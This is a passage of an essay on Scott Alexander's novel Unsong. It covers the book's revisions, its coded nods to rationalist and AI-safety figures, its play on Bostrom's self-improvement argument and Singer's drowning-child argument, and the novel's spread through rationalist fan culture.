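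His favoured solution was to make Ngo a disguise for Sohu, the Comet King's daughter and Uriel's pupil. Sohu would see that Uriel was good at running the natural world but hopeless at politics, and after her father's death she would take on the political half of the job herself. An attack by Thamiel would disfigure her and surround her with an aura of evil, hiding her identity. She would then use UNSONG to bring almost every country under her control. This would have tied the agency much more closely to the title, because its terrifying director would have been a good person all along.

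Alexander described different changes when he announced the revised paperback on Astral Codex Ten in 2024. He said he had rewritten three or four chapters, corrected the timeline and the history, and added more about the years from 2000 to 2015 and about how UNSONG began. He gave the politics more depth, with new rulers such as the Caliph of California, and replaced Ngo with Ash Bentham, whom he described as "equally sinister, but actual-character-development-having". His announcement did not mention a world government or Sohu in disguise.

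Alexander has left the online serial unchanged, partly to give people a reason to buy the book and partly in case some preferred the original. Several readers commenting on Astral Codex Ten were sorry to lose Ngo, though one thought the revelations about her had little impact because she had appeared only twice. Another took the new director's surname as a reference to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. Many asked for a Kindle edition, and one pointed out the irony of publishing a novel about fighting copy protection on a platform famous for it.

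## How does the novel's vocabulary circulate in rationalist culture?

Alexander borrowed many of the novel's jokes from its future readers. In Chapter 5, Aaron wakes up hung over in a strange house and studies the bookshelf to find out who lives there. He sees Nachman Bernstein's *Divinity*, Gebron and Eleazar's *Kabbalah: A Modern Approach* and the collected works of Eliezer ben Moshe. He doesn't own half of these books and wants them badly, though the house belongs to a sect that objects to coveting.

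Alexander explained the shelf's references in his notes to *Unsong*. *Divinity* stands for *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines far smarter than people. Gebron and Eleazar are Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard textbook on artificial intelligence. Their fictional names are their surnames spelled roughly backwards in mock Hebrew. Eliezer ben Moshe, or "Eliezer, son of Moshe," is Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose father is named Moshe and whose long series of essays, the Sequences, are LessWrong's founding texts. Alexander later learned that a famous kabbalist had been named Elazar ben Moshe.

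Other authors on the shelf appear under coded names. Alexander replaced the Hebrew letter at the start of each name with the previous one in the alphabet. Yud is the tenth letter and tet the ninth, so Yudkowsky appears a second time as "Tetkowsky the futurist". Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, becomes Chetlock, and Franz Kafka becomes Yudka. The five real names in this row begin with consecutive letters, from chet to lamed, so a reader who recognises one can easily work out the others.

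A reader called Sniffnoy explained the shelf in the comments, and Alexander called the explanation "pretty spot-on" in Unsong's *Author's Note 1*. Aaronson was pleased to find his own book on the shelf, where *Quantum Computing Since Democritus* had become Ben Aharon's *Gematria Since Adam*. Gematria is the practice of reading letters as numbers.

Some of the characters also come from this world. Alexander based Robin Minstrell, the Comet King's wife, partly on Kelsey Piper, a journalist and effective altruist. Her surname is a pun, since a piper is a kind of minstrel. Simeon Azore, the investor who wants Names for weapons, is Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook. Azore sounds like azure, a color close to teal, which sounds like Thiel. Katja Grace, a researcher known for surveying AI experts about the future, contributed a riddle about what an apple and an orange have in common. The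 answer is that they both "foretell leaves falling", which works only when spoken, because the apple foretells Eve's falling.

### The second computer

Aaron's plan for his laptop is the novel's most elaborate joke about a rationalist idea, Bostrom's argument that an intelligent machine could use its intelligence to gain more. The machine could earn money for extra hardware, as Aaron hopes to, and write better software for itself. Bostrom thought this might take a machine from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or even minutes.

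In his version of the argument, the speed of improvement equals the effort put into it divided by the difficulty of improving further. A cleverer machine puts in more effort, but whether its progress speeds up or stalls depends on whether effort or difficulty grows faster.

In Chapter 4 of Unsong, Aaron has an old MacBook named Sarah. Sarah could do the work of 600 factories by running the program Llull day and night. Aaron says there are about a thousand factories in the world, and he generously counts Sarah as equal to all of them. He would buy a second computer and work up to a supercomputer connected to hundreds of loudspeakers, which would give him "the power to remake worlds".

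Bostrom's machine becomes godlike in a loose sense, whereas Aaron's would become godlike by reading out the names of God until it hit the right one.

Aaron's version is weaker than Bostrom's because he adds more computers but not smarter ones, while each extra letter still makes the search twenty-two times longer, so the difficulty, in Bostrom's terms, grows very fast. Aaron partly sees this, since his plan ends with hiring a clever mathematician to narrow the search, which Bostrom's machine would do itself.

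Readers recognised the argument within a few comments. One wrote that if a soul brings free will, Aaron has created "effectively a Strong AI. On a Macbook." Another predicted that the laptop would discover a string of Names and refuse to hand them over, because a being with a soul has no owner. A third thought the danger was exaggerated, since a computer with a soul would still only run its program, making it no more dangerous than a stone with one.

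A reader called Furslid replied that an obedient computer could be dangerous too. An automatic laboratory that tried every possible chemical reaction in large quantities would eventually produce an explosion or a cloud of poison, and Llull similarly tries out Names by speaking them. Someone else thought that people who speak a Name unknowingly get only the surge of power, and that the effect needs some intention. Another reader then asked whether Llull's programmers had set INTENT_TO_USE_DIVINE_NAMES to zero or one.

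### From the drowning child to Hell

The Singers owe their name partly to a philosopher. In Interlude ג of Unsong, the narrator says that the hidden meaning of "singer" is "someone who tries to be good", after Peter Singer. He retells Singer's best-known thought experiment, in which a man walks past a drowning child because saving her would ruin his $100 coat. Everyone agrees that this is wrong. But $100 could also buy food or malaria medicine for a child in another country, so anybody who buys the coat instead is making the same choice as the man at the pond. (Charity evaluators put the real cost of saving a life at several thousand dollars, which makes goodness more expensive but leaves the argument alone.)

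The real Singer published this argument in 1972. Its premise, quoted in *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds*, Neri's review of a book about the thought experiment, is that we ought to prevent bad things when we can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance". The usual objection is that this is too demanding, because there is always another child. The narrator answers that the Bible is just as demanding, and quotes Jesus telling a man to sell everything he has and give the money to the poor. At the end of the interlude, someone protests that people only want to be "less than maximally saintly sometimes", and someone else asks what they think compromise with sin is.

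In the novel, Singer changes his mind after the sky breaks. People now know that Hell exists and that billions are in it forever, so he announces that feeding the poor and curing diseases are useless. From then on he ends every speech with "Hell must be destroyed", much as the Roman senator Cato reportedly ended his by demanding the destruction of Carthage. A car bomb kills Singer on the way to a talk in Salt Lake City.

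If we compare only the amount of suffering, Singer is right, because endless suffering is worse than any finite amount caused by malaria. But the premise of the 1972 paper covers only what we have the power to prevent, and Singer has no proven way to destroy Hell. He could argue that even a tiny chance of ending infinite suffering is worth more than a certain cure for malaria. But any chance of preventing an infinite loss, whether tiny or good, has infinite value, so the calculation gives him no reason to prefer a sensible plan to a hopeless one. Pascal's Wager, the argument that a small chance of eternal bliss makes it rational to believe in God, has the same problem.

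The interlude also covers Georg Cantor, the mathematician who showed that some infinities are larger than others. His work doesn't help Singer, because half of Cantor's smallest infinity is the same size as the whole. Singer would have to give up multiplying and choose the plan most likely to work.

Some readers found the fictional Singer easier to follow than the real one. One, who was not an effective altruist, said he would support Singer in the world of the novel. Another was happy to destroy Hell but could no more do the maximum good at every moment than "pray without ceasing". A third thought Hell made a better cause because it is a definite thing that people can picture getting rid of.

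### "Somebody has to and no one else will"

The Comet King's saying about duty has spread well beyond the novel's comment section. Crossman calls it a phrase "you'll hear around this community sometimes" in *Does Somebody Have To, and Will Somebody Else*, a speech for Secular Solstice, a winter gathering where rationalists sing songs and give talks about darkness and hope. Crossman says that characters in the novel usually use the line shortly before attempting something important. It appeals to people who look at the world's failings, from broken windows to plague and death, and think that maybe they could fix them.

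The line, which solstice listeners may know only as encouragement, is much grimmer at the end of the book, where the Comet King mutters it over his dead children just before he stabs himself. According to Alexander's notes, the Comet King is reading Aaron's mind and answering a question Aaron has been thinking about from the Persian poem the *Rubaiyat*.

Crossman's title turns the saying into two good questions. Sometimes nobody has to do the thing, and when nobody else will, it may be because they have decided it was a bad idea. Suppose ten people could each take some harmful step, and each has a five per cent chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about forty per cent, and that person would say "no one else will." Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

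The novel gives the Comet King an excuse that readers who adopt his motto lack, because he is half archangel and they are not. The philosopher R. M. Hare contrasted an archangel, who can work out the best action in every case without error, with a "prole", who is biased and fallible and does better to follow simple rules. In one chapter somebody dismisses the Comet King's human ancestors as "random proles", and Alexander explains in a note that the Comet King is literally half archangel and half prole, which makes him Hare's perfect moral agent.

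*comet solstice reading*, a text on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about stamina. Its author believes that we live at the hinge of history, with eternity in the balance, and admires the Comet King for meeting such a situation head on. But after watching people try to live purely as the Comet King, the author concludes that nobody can keep it up, and advises combining something of him with patience for "the human form" to avoid burning out. This treats the Comet King as a personality type that people can adopt in part, whereas in the novel he is one person who dies because he never stops.

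### The song

Each of the novel's four books has a title page with a stanza of "HaMephorash", a song by an alternative Leonard Cohen to the tune of the real one's "Hallelujah". On the day the last chapter appeared, Jeff Kaufman, a musician and effective altruist, put the stanzas together in *haMephorash* (2017), a post on his blog jefftk. He and his wife, Julia, also recorded the song. He links to it from a later post about a music party after an effective altruism conference. The Bayesian Choir, a rationalist singing group, had already recorded it, and a commenter recommended the choir's version on 10 May in MetaFilter's *The last chapter of Unsong will be posted this Sunday* (2017).

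In "Hallelujah", Cohen names the chords as he sings them. In Alexander's version, the singer names letters of the Shem haMephorash instead. The first stanza has "a tav, a resh", for the T and R of "the reason", the opening words of God's answer to Ana. The second has eight more letters, which stand for the next eight words. Anyone who sings this version is therefore reciting the start of the Name that destroys Hell in the novel.

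A reader in the comments on Unsong's *book 2 exodus* realised that the song was spelling something. The lyrics give only ten of the seventy-two letters, but this reader thought that singing the whole song should set off the Explicit Name for anyone who knew the Hebrew alphabet, and called it "the culmination of the Unitarian project". Other readers eventually found the remaining letters, and Alexander rewarded them with his notes, two years late.

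The last stanza puts the Comet King's saying in the past tense, "Somebody had to, no one would", and has him standing "against the whole unsong". People who sing it use the novel's title in Ana's sense, as a word for evil, and not as the agency's name.

### Coincidences, whales and shirts

Aaron's refrain, "nothing is ever a coincidence", soon became a joke between Alexander and his readers. A woman who had once lived in a Silicon Valley group house called Ithaka wrote to ask Alexander why he was writing a story about her life. He had never heard of her or the house, and he told the story in an author's note, adding that nothing is ever a coincidence. Aaron means this as a principle of science, whereas Alexander means roughly the opposite, that coincidences are everywhere if you look.

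Alexander wanted the book to give readers the feeling kabbalists have of seeing connections everywhere without being sure that any of them are real. Readers began finding such connections themselves. After the chapter about Singer's death, someone rewrote the ballad of Joe Hill, a union songwriter whom Utah executed in Salt Lake City, so that Singer "went on to altruize". Alexander had planned the parallel with Hill, but readers then noticed two coincidences he hadn't planned. Pete Seeger had recorded the ballad, and its lyrics were on a site called unionsongs.com. One reader stared at the address for ten seconds before realizing that it didn't say "Unsong".

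The method also makes it easy to fix a failed match. One reader guessed early on that the Comet King was the Messiah because the Hebrew for "comet" adds up to 369, close to the 363 for "the Messiah". Another pointed out that some Jews pronounce the word "moshiach", and that this spelling adds a vav, which is worth six, exactly the difference. The guess was right, but it is hard to see what numbers could have counted against it. A third reader reached the same conclusion from a verse in the Book of Numbers that compares the Messiah to a star, which is much better evidence.

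Readers also picked up smaller habits, such as Ana's way of swearing by saying "euphemism", which spread to the comments within a chapter or two. Whale puns are a running joke in the novel. Aaron gets his introduction to Ana by claiming that the widows in a poem by Byron were "loud in their whale", and he wins her over by explaining that King Ahab built the Whaling Wall because he couldn't reach Moby Dick from Jerusalem. Alexander's notes list many more, including the Narwhals of Jericho and the Gospel according to Fluke. The puns keep whales in the reader's mind until Leviathan appears at the end.

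The novel's Singers wear shirts with a large yud, the tenth letter of the Hebrew alphabet, for the tenth commandment, "Thou shalt not covet". Readers made real ones, and Alexander posted photographs of "fans taking a strong position against coveting". Others started a forum on Reddit, drew Uriel and Apollo 8, and wrote a mashup with the musical *Hamilton*. Many people misremember the Berenstain Bears children's books as the Berenstein Bears, so as a prank, one of the people running the novel's website wrote a script that showed different visitors different spellings whenever the word appeared in a comment. This started a huge argument, and some people began to doubt their sanity.

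Some of this went back into the book. A reader suggested the line in which Uriel accuses the Apollo 8 astronauts of breaking the universe with a buffer overflow attack, which hacks a computer by feeding it more data than it has room for. Another reader designed a cover for *Kabbalah: A Modern Approach*. Alexander put it at the top of a fan art post in *Author Archives* and asked the artist to come forward, because he couldn't find out who had made it.
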